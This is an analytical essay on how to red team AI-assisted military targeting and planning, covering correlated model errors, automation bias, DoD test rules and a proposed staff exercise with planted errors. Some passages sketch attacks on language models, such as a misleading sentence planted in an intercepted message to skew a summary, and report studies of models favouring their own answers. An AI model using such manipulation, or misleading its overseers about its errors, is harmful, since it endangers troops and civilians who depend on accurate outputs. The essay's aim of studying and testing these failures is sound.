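A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI more modestly during an exercise at Fort Polk. Three of its officers write for the Modern War Institute that the executive officer brought pointed AI-generated questions to a staff meeting, such as what happens to the fire plan if the main attack breaches thirty minutes early. In the same exercise, AI tools invented names for control measures and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, and the section chiefs caught the errors. Asking AI for questions is probably safer, since a false travel time can end up in an order and a silly question only wastes a minute.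 The officers recommend AI for red teaming but don't report how many of its questions exposed a real flaw.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe a less encouraging case. On 1 July 2025, students wrote policy proposals in response to a scenario involving a Chinese cyber-attack. None of them mentioned Taiwan, and neither did Donovan. The lead facilitator pointed out the omission at the end. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that these models can't reason about what their data gives them no reason to expect, though they call their evidence anecdotal. One exercise can't show that much, and the model might well have named Taiwan if somebody had asked which regional disputes the proposals ignored. But it worked from the same scenario as the students and made the same omission, which is a serious fault in a red team.

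Newer models may do better. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College*, faculty panels gave the college's oral examination to models including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and no examiner failed any of them. But the examination only required the models to answer questions, so it doesn't show whether they can notice questions that nobody has asked, as a red team must.

Experiments on the individual techniques have had mixed results. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that combined scenario analysis with a premortem, and the prompt did not significantly improve the models' forecasts. Forecasting is a different task from criticising a plan, but a premortem benefits from participants who know different things, and a single model has no other participants.

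An AI devil's advocate may help people who already have doubts. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member felt less isolated when a language model also objected, although participants called its effect on decisions subtle and some doubted it was worth the mental effort. A captain might find it easier to support the machine's objection than to contradict his colonel first. But an AI devil's advocate could also create too much doubt. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that one made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong advice but more likely to reject its good advice. In the targeting cell, officers would stop more bad pairings and also more correct ones.

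### When the planner and the critic share a model

MeriTalk reports that AI agents under the Thunderforge contract would also simulate scenarios and refine courses of action. One system could therefore help to write a plan and then criticise it. If the same model does both jobs, its review may miss the errors it made in planning. For example, if the model learned a wrong figure for how far a brigade can move in a night, a plan based on that figure could be impossible to carry out and still pass the model's review.

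Switching to another model may help less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more errors, and so did models from the same company. A model that graded less accurate models gave them too much credit, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

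Other fields show a similar pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. These studies didn't test reviews of military plans, so the exact figures may not apply there.

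A model that reviews its own work has further problems. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output, though they corrected the same errors when they came from an outside source. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that more capable models, acting as judges, tended to prefer their own answers even when a better one was available.

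The most direct test of using a second model to review the first comes from software. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by that model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a different model's raised this to 56.7%, about 21 more errors, but still missed more than four in ten. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheap outside model was no better than the original.

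Suppose a planning model leaves a serious flaw in 20 of every 100 plans. A critic that catches 70% of those flaws misses six. If the critic shares many of the planner's weaknesses and catches only 30%, it misses 14, and each of those plans reaches the commander with a clean review. Using a different model as the critic would not protect against an outdated database entry if both models read the same database.

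Shared errors may also enter a plan early. At Marine Command and Staff College, students were more likely to use a language model during mission analysis than in later steps, according to War on the Rocks. Planners make many of their assumptions at that step.

Wilcox and Metcalf advise people to think a problem through before they consult a model. The division's red team could write down its own objections first, then give the plan to a strong model in a fresh session and treat the answers as leads to check. That model should come from a different developer than the planners' model. None of the Army trials compared a model's objections with those of a trained red team. The planted-flaw test of human red teams could include that comparison if some staffs got a language model instead of a red team and others got both.

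## What does a technical red team miss when AI shapes the decision?

The technical red team found three weaknesses in the targeting cell, but it was looking for ways in which an enemy could hurt the cell, and none of the eight failure modes needs an enemy. The team might still come across some of them along the way:

| Failure mode | Would an attack reveal it? | What the team would still not know |
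|---|---|---|
| Stale or missing data | Partly: if nobody notices a false record for nine hours, nobody is likely to notice an old one | How many records are already wrong |
| Distribution shift | Partly: new camouflage shows that the model copes badly with change | How the model copes with snow |
| Stand-in for the commander's aim | Seldom: the team could lure the tool with cheap lorries | Whether the commander wants lorries |
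| Overconfident presentation | Partly: the screen might give a decoy 96% | How often 96% is right on an ordinary day |
| Automation bias | Only if the officers take part and have used the tool for weeks | How fast the bias builds up |
| Too little time | Yes, if the team floods the cell with false targets | Whether the cell copes without the flood |
| Options that share one error | Yes: the team alters one record and every option changes | Probably little |
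| Unclear responsibility | Partly: the team sees that nobody reacted | Who should have reacted |

Technical teams do better here than one might expect. When options share an error, a technical team is probably more useful than an analytic one, because it can alter a record and see how the options change instead of asking planners what the options depend on. Where the answer is "partly", the attack usually produces one clear example of the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

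### Faults that exist before the attack

SABER's score divides a system's performance under attack by its performance when it isn't attacked. This makes sense for comparing attacks, but any fault the system already had cancels out.

Suppose the tool makes 60 proposals an hour. In summer, 54 are correct, and decoys cut this to 36. In winter, only 27 are correct because the model's training data had no snow, and the same decoys cut this to 18. The ratio is 0.67 in both seasons, so if the attack takes the same time and money, the score is the same. But in winter more than half of the proposals are wrong even without an attack. The team would have the raw numbers and could report them, but it might leave them out because its customer asked about attacks.

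Protecting a record from tampering also doesn't make it accurate. The outdated entry reported at Minab required no intruder. A red team that tried and failed to break into that database would have correctly reported that it was hard to break into, but could still have missed the outdated entry.

### What the officers do with the output

SABER's score has no term for human decisions, because performance means only a vehicle's speed or a drone's success rate. The invented score for the targeting cell has a similar gap, because it counts the tool's correct proposals. Suppose the team sets out its decoys on two shifts. The officers on one shift catch 80% of wrong pairings and those on the other catch 20%, and neither pair rejects a correct one:

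| Per hour | Alert shift | Careless shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pairings approved, without and with decoys | 54, then 36 | 54, then 36 |
| Wrong pairings approved, without and with decoys | 1.2, then 4.8 | 4.8, then 19.2 |
| Score if performance is the number of correct pairings | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Score if performance is the share of approved pairings that are correct | 1.90 | 2.33 |

The careless shift approves four times as many wrong strikes, but the attack gets the same score on both shifts if the team counts only correct pairings. Counting after the officers have decided doesn't help, because both shifts approve the same number of correct pairings. The team has to count wrong approvals too. Any team that borrows DARPA's formula could do this, so the problem is the choice of measure, which is fairly easy to fix.

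Getting the officers to behave normally is harder. People who know that a red team is visiting look for tricks. Even if nobody tells them, a one-week trial of a new tool gives automation bias little time to build up. Both effects would make the catch rate look better than it would be in the third month of a war.

SABER leaves out language models, and a technical red team could also miss an attack on one. Suppose a model summarises the evidence for each pairing, and an enemy plants a misleading sentence in a message he expects the division to intercept. The summary might then leave out a doubt about the target. The pairing would not change, so a team that counted correct proposals would find no effect, but the officer would be more likely to approve a bad pairing.

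### A system that changes after the test

Retraining can undo a repair, and the DoD may also replace a model entirely. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the DoD was working to replace the Anthropic products then in use in US operations in Iran with a different language model. The Trump administration had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over safeguards on military use. A red team testing the old model could hardly have planned for its replacement.

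Some of the team's work would still apply, because the sensors, databases and data links would stay the same. But the team would have to repeat every attack that relied on how the old model processed a prompt. Some of those attacks would no longer work on the new model, and others might work for the first time.

The users also change, so a test with experienced targeting officers is weak evidence about how a lance corporal with a new account will use the system. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional combatant command already uses the Maven Smart System, and that the deputy defense secretary wants to give it stable funding as a "program of record". By October, the Marine Corps had told units at every echelon to give authorised personnel their own accounts, according to a DefenseScoop report summarised in The Vanguard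 USA's *GAO* (2026).

### No mandate to reject the concept

Suppose the technical red team notices that two officers cannot properly check 60 pairings an hour. This finding has no obvious place in the team's report, because the other findings each have an attack, an effect and a repair. Here nobody attacked anything, and the developer can't repair the problem. The commander who approved the concept of operations needs to hear about it, but he may not be the team's customer.

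A sensible team would mention it anyway, but alongside three break-ins that the team can prove, an opinion about staffing would be the easiest finding to ignore. The team also has no particular expertise in how a division should fight. If it said that striking 60 targets an hour would not prevent a counter-attack, the planners could reasonably ask how a group of hackers would know.

### Where AI red teamers draw the line

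People who red team language models also mostly define the job narrowly. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of hostile prompts. Twenty described red teaming as searching an enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model misbehave. They judged their work largely by the share of attacks that succeeded and how much of the space they had covered. The other two saw it more as detecting bad content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction. Neither description includes the person who acts on the model's answer.

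Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and assesses one answer. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English. An analyst also has a multi-turn conversation when he picks a target, asks for strike options and then asks again when the target moves. Each answer might look harmless on its own while the sequence leads him to a decision he would not have made in one step.

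The interviewees also tended to assess harm to people in general without asking who would use the model. None had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red teaming. But one pointed out that a successful attack isn't always harmful, because a model that agrees to explain how to build a bomb may give instructions that don't work. Another asked what the application was for before choosing the data to attack it with. A targeting cell needs this second approach, because the harm depends on whether an officer believes the model's answer and how the guns are then used.

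The participants included fifteen doctoral students and one high school student, not military red teamers, and the study left out work on security exploits. A DoD team whose job is to attack weapons probably thinks more about the mission, which its reports have to cover. The paper also attributes the "search" view to training in reinforcement learning, which is doubtful because only four participants gave machine learning or reinforcement learning as their background. Still, a headquarters that hires language-model specialists and simply asks them to red team its tool may well get a list of successful prompts.

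### The case for leaving people to operational testing

A tester could fairly reply that a red team was never supposed to judge the officers. The Department of Defense (DoD) has operational tests for that. Its rules for testing AI-enabled systems are in *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024.

The manual covers attacks under "live fire" testing, which examines whether a system survives attack and whether its weapons do enough damage. Testers have to include data poisoning, evasion and other counter-AI techniques, as well as interrogation (querying a system to get information out of it) and extraction. The glossary defines extraction only as using AI to retrieve information from data, but security researchers usually use the term to mean copying a model or recovering its training data.

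For the people, the manual has a separate list. Testers must evaluate how well humans and the system work together, including:

- the tasks of the system and its human, and what might stop them from succeeding
- how easy the system is to use
- how often it does its tasks correctly or does something unintended, how fast it responds, and how much work it can handle
- how well users can predict and interpret its actions, even when it leaves its normal range of performance
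- whether there is confidence between user and system
- whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome
- the quality of the instructions and other support that users receive
- how effective and suitable the human-machine team is as a whole.

The manual covers several of the red team's blind spots well. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developer never sees. It must include examples from new conditions, which should expose a model trained without examples of snow. The manual also requires criteria for retesting a system after it enters service, timely detection of changes in its data, and support for returning to an earlier version if a new one causes problems.

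The list is less precise about the catch rate for wrong pairings, the number that matters most to the targeting cell. That rate would fit under recognising unexpected behaviour, but a tester could also read that item as being about crashes and strange outputs, and a wrong pairing usually looks just like a right one. The item on confidence could even reward officers for not checking the tool, because an officer who has stopped checking it is very confident in it. A good tester would compare the officers' confidence with the tool's accuracy, and would count wrong approvals whether or not the list named them.

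### The exclusion of generative AI

The reply is weaker for newer kinds of AI, because the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". (In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.) The Department of Defense promised to update the manual once test procedures for these types had matured.

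The update does not seem to have been published. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a list with entries up to 10 July 2026, shows no change to the manual since its publication. In February 2026, the department issued a new manual on cyber testing during development.

Under this exclusion, the manual's operational test procedures for AI would cover the model that recognises vehicles in the targeting cell, but not a language model that writes a paragraph to justify each pairing. SABER, the main research programme on attacks, would not cover the language model either, although that paragraph is the part of the screen most likely to persuade a hurried officer. Oddly, the manual does tell testers to plan for hallucinations, which its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful "generated content".

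None of this forbids testing a language model. The DoD's general rules on operational testing presumably still apply, and a tester could borrow the manual's list of human-machine measures, most of which suit a chatbot. But a programme manager short of time could point to the exclusion and say that no approved procedure exists.

### Fewer people to check the tests

The manual came from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts there, saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tracked the results in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

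| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Everything else | 60 | 21 | 31 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

(News reports give other starting figures, from 82 to 126 civilians, perhaps because they count different things.)

The cyber assessment programme has almost recovered, but the land warfare section, which would probably handle an Army targeting tool, has about a quarter of its former posts. If this pattern lasts, the office will be better at overseeing red-team attacks on the network than at assessing whether soldiers can use the information the tool displays.

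The office's oversight list also fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended. Even so, the load rose from about three programmes per civilian post to nearly four, though this is a rough measure because not everyone in the office assesses programmes. Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, often outside their fields, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). As of February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route for buying new equipment, and an AI tool could easily be bought that way.

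The armed services still run the tests themselves despite these cuts. *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (Defense One, 2025) reports former officials' view that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO identified a risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not report a case where this had happened. But a second opinion is most useful where the methods are new and people still disagree about what to measure, as they do for human-AI teams.

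Outsiders can no longer easily follow what the office finds. On 30 July 2026 it moved 25 years of unclassified annual reports to a network that requires a military identity card, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The DoD argued that adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. The danger is real, but Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the law requires the office to publish the annual reports online. Independent researchers now have one fewer source for finding out whether anyone has measured how often officers catch an AI tool's mistakes.

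The manual also refers testers to the Chief Digital and AI Office's toolkit for the DoD's ethical principles on AI. According to The Vanguard USA, a later GAO report found that the office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

### Newer guidance and a proposed test system

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers testing during development. It includes methods for measuring how people and autonomous systems perform together, but describes the department's measures as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also lists incomplete, untestable or poorly defined concepts of operations among the main difficulties for testers. Testers can usefully ask for a clearer concept, but making it clearer doesn't establish that it is a good idea.

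The guidebook would not apply to the targeting cell in any case, because it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". This may only be a division of labour, since the Department of Defense has a separate *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, from February 2025. But the September guidebook excludes software that picks targets for the guns, as long as an officer approves each shot, even though it clearly covers a driverless truck that carries ammunition.

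A March 2026 request to industry comes much closer to what the cell needs. The Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked for a system that could test any developer's AI, in a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), they wanted automated red teaming with hostile prompts, simulated network failures, and a way for experts to assess workload and mission performance for humans alone, AI alone and the two together. Peck's *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that the test should show whether human-AI teams do better than humans or AI alone. The DoD does not appear to have announced a winner, so the request shows only what it wants to measure.

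The three-way comparison is a good design because it tests whether the officers add anything. Suppose the tool alone would send 54 correct pairings and six wrong ones to the guns every hour. Officers who catch half of the wrong ones, but also reject a tenth of the correct ones, would send 48.6 correct and three wrong. They would prevent three bad strikes but lose 5.4 good ones, so the team beats the tool alone only if preventing a bad strike is worth more than 1.8 good ones. Most commanders would set that value far higher when the bad strike might hit a school or a friendly platoon. But the testers can't choose the value for them, and without it the testers can't say which arrangement performed better.

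## Which kind suits a concept of operations that depends on AI?

The commander of the invented division has to decide what to do about his targeting cell, and his staff can't spend months checking whether it is sound. He could have either an analytic or a technical red team lead the examination, put both kinds of people on one team, or keep two separate teams that share their findings. There is a reasonable case for each of these four options.

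### Who should lead

The case for an analytic lead is that a concept of operations is a set of claims, which somebody has to list before anyone can test them. Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, in *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, argue that concerns found in high-level red teaming should drive the technical work. In their example, an organisation worries that the chatbot it wants for its website might reveal private information, and a technical team then tests whether it can. They also recommend the "five whys", a Toyota technique in which people from different departments keep asking why. In the targeting cell, a supply officer who keeps asking why the division wants 60 pairings an hour might learn that the number is simply what the tool can produce.

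An analytic review is also quicker. Suppose it takes one week, a technical trial takes six, and each stops one concept in four. Starting with the review then takes an average of 5.5 weeks per concept (1 + 0.75 × 6), and starting with the trial takes 6.75 (6 + 0.75 × 1). If the review stopped only one concept in ten, the trial would have to stop more than six in ten for starting with it to take less time.

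The case for a technical lead is that often nobody outside the vendor has tested the claims about the tool, and discussion can't settle them. If one day of trials showed that half of the tool's winter proposals were wrong, the division would not need to spend a week arguing about shift patterns. But a team that starts from the tool tends to accept the concept without questioning it, and a list of completed repairs can make a bad concept look ready.

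A single mixed team would need far fewer handovers. The engineer could tell the analysts that two tools read the same database, and the analysts could tell the engineer which errors would matter most. However, a mixed team writes one report, in which a proven break-in will probably draw attention away from an argument about staffing. People who work together for weeks also start to share blind spots. Two independent teams avoid these problems, but they cost more, and each may assume that the other is testing the officers.

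The commander can combine the answers to the two arguments, because who leads is mostly a question of order and whether to have one team or two is mostly a question of independence. For the targeting cell, it probably makes sense to have two teams that report separately, with the analysts going first and borrowing an engineer. Somebody also has to test the officers, and neither team is well placed to do that alone.

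### The case for joining the two levels

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that AI red teaming has shrunk from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in models. They would join "micro-level" red teaming, which attacks the model, to "macro-level" red teaming, which examines the whole system at seven stages of its life. The questions below apply their stages to the targeting cell:

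| Stage | A question for the targeting cell |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does the division need AI for this, and what must the tool never do? |
| Design | Will the officers rely on it too much, and how does the screen show doubt? |
| Data | Which kinds of target or terrain are missing from the training data? |
| Development | Who could tamper with the code or with the libraries it uses? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, does the cell lose everything or only part of the tool? |
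| Maintenance | Would anyone notice accuracy falling by 1% a week? |
| Retirement | Will officers expect the next tool to have the same strengths as this one? |

The advice to ask about over-reliance at the design stage is good, because a developer can change a screen much more easily before officers have learned to use it.

Majumdar and colleagues also want the analysts and the technical team to share findings with each other. If the analysts learn that reports of friendly positions arrive late, the technical team should make an early attack on the database that holds them. If the technical team then changes a record and nobody notices for nine hours, the analysts should lower their rating of the assumption that the records are reliable. The paper also recommends pairing red teaming with ordinary testing and looking for slow effects such as changes in users' behaviour.

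The paper argues for the framework but doesn't report a trial of it. Majumdar and colleagues admit that it would require organisations to change how they work, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that tools for tracking weaknesses across a whole system still need developing. The same three people wrote the piece about critical thinking, so neither independently supports the other. Their macro level is also wider than analytic red teaming. It includes, for example, the security of software libraries, which a team of planners could not assess, so a division that wanted to use the framework would still have to decide who does each part.

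### C2Next, two years later

The US Army has been working on a version of this problem with C2Next, a planned command-and-control system that soldiers would use through a single application. AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, which appears to date from 2024, reports that Nathaniel Bastian's team at the Army Cyber Institute advised on the system's design and was helping to develop a framework for assessing it, including how to red team it. Bastian led the institute's data division and later took charge of SABER.

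Bastian said that test exercises, playbooks and tabletop games for such an AI-enabled system "don't really exist". The Threat System Management Office, which usually does the Army's red teaming, had never attacked a system's AI. He thought it might take another couple of years to train engineers and give them easy-to-use tools. The institute had a platform called PROTECT, which runs simulated attacks on a model and its data and reports the weaknesses. He expected the risk to grow as the system moved onto smaller devices. All of this concerned security, and the article mentions no plan to test how a staff would respond to a wrong recommendation.

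By 2026 the Army was testing the system, now usually called NGC2, with whole divisions. Bailey and Walker (2026) report in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* that in May a red team attacked units of the 4th Infantry Division with cyber and electronic warfare during an exercise against a live opposing force. Commanders used AI tools to recognise targets, predict supply needs and plan missions, and fire support officers used the system to send missions to the guns. The stated goals included a shorter time from sensor to decision, faster decisions, less mental effort, and systems that stay available under attack.

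That list has no goal for how many false targets the officers should catch. Bailey and Walker work in Army public communications, and the exercise may have measured more than they reported. But if speed was the main measure of the officers' decisions, an officer who approved everything immediately would have done very well.

The Army's security checks look more thorough. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that every application goes through code scans and risk assessments. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences over the past year, and in a recent test, monitoring software automatically quarantined an application that was behaving strangely. But 40 applications form 780 pairs, and one application could pass an outdated position to another even if neither had a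 fault that a code scan would find.

Quarantine also takes a tool away from people who may depend on it. During the same summer's exercise at Fort Irwin, connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the platform. Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use their tablets. The division's commander afterwards called the system "functional but not optimized", according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

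### A staff exercise with planted errors

The missing examination is an exercise in which the staff does its normal work while the organisers secretly insert wrong AI outputs. It is a larger version of the timed trial that the analytic red team suggested for the two officers.

Asking the officers whether they would catch a bad pairing is no substitute for testing them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Targeting officers do different work, but there is no obvious reason they would judge themselves better.

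The planted errors should be hard to spot because, as Kahn and colleagues point out, AI errors now tend to be plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a useful procedure from work on AI in science. The tester introduces a single known error into a verified answer, then compares the results of a neutral request with those of an explicit instruction to audit. In the targeting cell, the organisers could take a correct pairing, change only the position of a friendly platoon, and tell some officers to work normally and others to look for errors.

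The comparison helps to explain why officers miss errors. If they catch 50% of errors when working normally and 85% when told to look for them, they can see the errors but have stopped looking. If the figures are 50% and 52%, the problem is more likely to be the screen, the time limit or the officers' training.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the person can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The exercise should therefore record when an officer noticed a problem, whether he identified it correctly, and whether he stopped the mission before the guns would have fired. An officer may be right to reject a pairing but do so 30 seconds too late to keep the platoon from coming under fire.

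The table below compares the three examinations. The ratings are judgements, because nobody appears to have run all three on the same concept.

| Failure mode | Analytic red team | Technical red team | Staff exercise with planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale or missing data | Strong: asks who updates each record, and where no sensor looks | Partial: shows that a false record can go unnoticed, but not how many are wrong | Partial: shows whether officers notice an old record |
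| Distribution shift | Partial: spots new conditions, but can't measure the loss of accuracy | Partial: tries changes an enemy could make, but may skip snow | Weak: the organisers choose the errors, so they learn little about when the model fails |
| Stand-in for the commander's aim | Strong: compares what the commander wants with what the tool maximises | Weak: can exploit the measure without knowing the aim | Partial: shows whether officers object to a run of cheap targets |
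| Overconfident presentation | Partial: asks what lies behind the 96% | Partial: finds individual false targets with high scores | Partial: shows whether a high score sways officers, but not whether it is right |
| Automation bias | Weak: can predict it, but not measure it | Weak: a short attack gives it no time to build up | Strong: measures it, if officers have used the tool for weeks |
| Too little time | Strong: simple arithmetic reveals it | Partial: shows the effect of a flood of false targets | Strong: gives a catch rate at each speed |
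| Options that share one error | Partial: planners may not know what the options share | Strong: changes one record and sees which options change | Partial: shows whether the staff notices, but only for the planted error |
| Unclear responsibility | Strong: asks each person who does the checking | Partial: shows that nobody reacted, but not who should have | Strong: shows who acts and who waits for somebody else |

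The analytic team has the highest number of strong ratings, which supports letting it go first. It can't replace the staff exercise, though, because the commander can't work out from a prediction of automation bias how many bad strikes to expect.

None of the three examinations is rated strong against distribution shift or overconfident presentation. Both problems need ordinary testing that compares the tool's answers and confidence figures with the truth on a large amount of fresh data. A commander who commissioned all three examinations but skipped this testing could still be badly surprised by the tool's performance in the first winter.

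### A joined sequence for the targeting cell

The three examinations could fit together in the following sequence. It is a reasoned but unproven proposal, and no published trial appears to have run it from start to finish.

1. The analytic team rewrites each important assumption as a claim that a test could prove false, and agrees a threshold with the commander before any testing.
2. The technical team tests the claims about the tool, with help from ordinary testers.
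3. The staff exercise tests the claims about people, using errors like those the technical team produced.
4. The commander accepts the concept, changes it or drops it, and records why.

The assumption that two minutes are enough becomes "officers catch at least 80% of wrong pairings in two minutes, in the tenth hour of a shift". With six wrong proposals an hour, that still lets through 1.2 an hour, or about 29 a day, which the commander may not have realised. If he would tolerate only 12 a day, or 0.5 an hour, the officers would have to catch about 92%:

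$$1 - \frac{0.5}{6} \approx 0.92$$

He might also set a stricter threshold for pairings near friendly troops or civilians than for those where a mistake would only waste ammunition on an empty field. Suppose he keeps the 80% threshold for now.

The pass mark has to be higher than the threshold, because officers can be lucky. A pair whose real catch rate is 80% would catch at least 40 of 50 planted errors more than half the time, but would catch 45 or more only about one time in 20. The commander could therefore require 45. The finished list might look like this, with invented results:

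| Claim | Pass mark | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's proposals are correct in this theatre | 54 of 60 an hour | Technical team, with independent test data | 51: fail |
| Decoys don't ruin the proposals | 45 of 60 still correct | Technical team, after the repair | 46: pass |
| Somebody notices a false record of a friendly unit | Within 10 minutes | Technical team, after the repair | 6 minutes: pass |
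| Officers catch wrong pairings in two minutes | 45 of 50 | Staff exercise | 31: fail |
| Officers don't reject too many correct pairings | At most 10% | Staff exercise | 6%: pass |
| The cell can work by hand | 12 pairings an hour | Staff exercise | 8: fail |
| Strikes at this rate help to prevent a counter-attack | No agreed figure | Wargame, then the commander's judgement | Unsettled |

The failures make each other worse, but someone has to combine the two reports to see this. The tool makes nine wrong proposals an hour instead of six, and the officers miss 38% of them instead of 20%, so about 3.4 wrong pairings an hour get through, nearly three times the planned 1.2.

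The commander could cut the rate to 30 pairings an hour, as the analytic team first advised, and run the exercise again. Suppose the officers now catch 46 of 50 wrong pairings. Of the 4.5 wrong proposals an hour, fewer than 0.4 would get through. The officers would also approve fewer correct pairings, down from about 48 an hour to 24. The commander would give up half of his correct strikes to avoid roughly nine in ten of the wrong ones. He might still drop the concept if the wargame suggested that 24 strikes an hour would not help.

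The officers' mistakes can also change what the other teams do next. If 14 of the 19 errors they missed in the first exercise involved old records of friendly units, the most urgent fix is to show the age of each record. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) supports sending such results to the people who write the concept as well as to the developer, because the concept and the system evolve together.

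Thresholds carry risks. A developer who learns which errors the organisers plant may fix only those, so the organisers should change them each time. A claim that nobody can put a number on may be dropped from the list, which is why the objective keeps its row. The thresholds may also be poor measures. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns that technical scores may not correlate with performance in operations, and advises programme offices to keep revising their measures with testers and users as the mission concept changes. The commander should still set the numbers before each round, because otherwise a disappointing result, such as 62%, could easily become the new standard.

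The staff exercise is the least proven part. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on human oversight is either theory or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. An exercise inside a working headquarters would be more realistic, but busier and harder to control. It might also show that training can't get the officers past 80%, in which case the division would need a second source of information or a slower concept of operations. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

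### How the answer changes with the system

The technical team should do most of the red teaming for a self-driving supply truck. Whether the truck stays on the road and arrives on time is easy to measure, and hardly anyone reviews its decisions one by one. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that "black box" components make performance unknown in untested scenarios, so the team needs to test the truck on many roads and in many kinds of weather. The analytic team can work quickly, but it should ask what happens to the brigade if half of the trucks stop on the same morning. A short staff exercise could test whether the human supervisor notices a truck that reports the wrong position.

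A target-recommendation tool needs the whole sequence, with the most effort on the staff exercise. The officer's approval is the main protection against a bad strike, so the concept of operations depends on how often officers catch bad recommendations, which nobody has measured. An organisation that could afford only one new trial should fund the staff exercise.

For a language model that drafts plans, the analytic team should lead, because its techniques work well on a single written plan. The technical team would look for ways to influence the model, such as a misleading sentence hidden in a captured document. In the staff exercise, the organisers could put a false assumption into a draft and see whether it remains in the order. Thresholds are harder to set for this model because plans differ so much. If the division later lets the model send instructions to units by itself, it should repeat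 the technical tests, because the model can then do harm before anyone reads the draft.

### What the UK's JSP 936 asks for

The UK's rules for military AI are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. They explicitly cover tools that help to develop courses of action. They do not mention red teaming, but they require or recommend many of the same things. The ministry uses "must" for what is compulsory and "should" for good practice:

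| Part of the sequence | What JSP 936 says |
|---|---|
| Thresholds | Teams must define performance targets for the operating context and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk |
| Attacks on the tool | Teams must analyse security threats, including poisoned data and misleading inputs, and report remaining weaknesses to whoever owns the risk |
| New conditions | Tests must cover the edges of the conditions the AI is designed for, and show that it behaves safely outside them |
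| Retraining | Teams must test both old and new behaviour after an update, and involve users in that testing |
| The officer's judgement | Where AI advises an operator, teams should identify alternative sources of information; an expert should check outputs that support important or risky decisions |
| Stopping | AI must not be adopted where too much uncertainty remains about whether it works |

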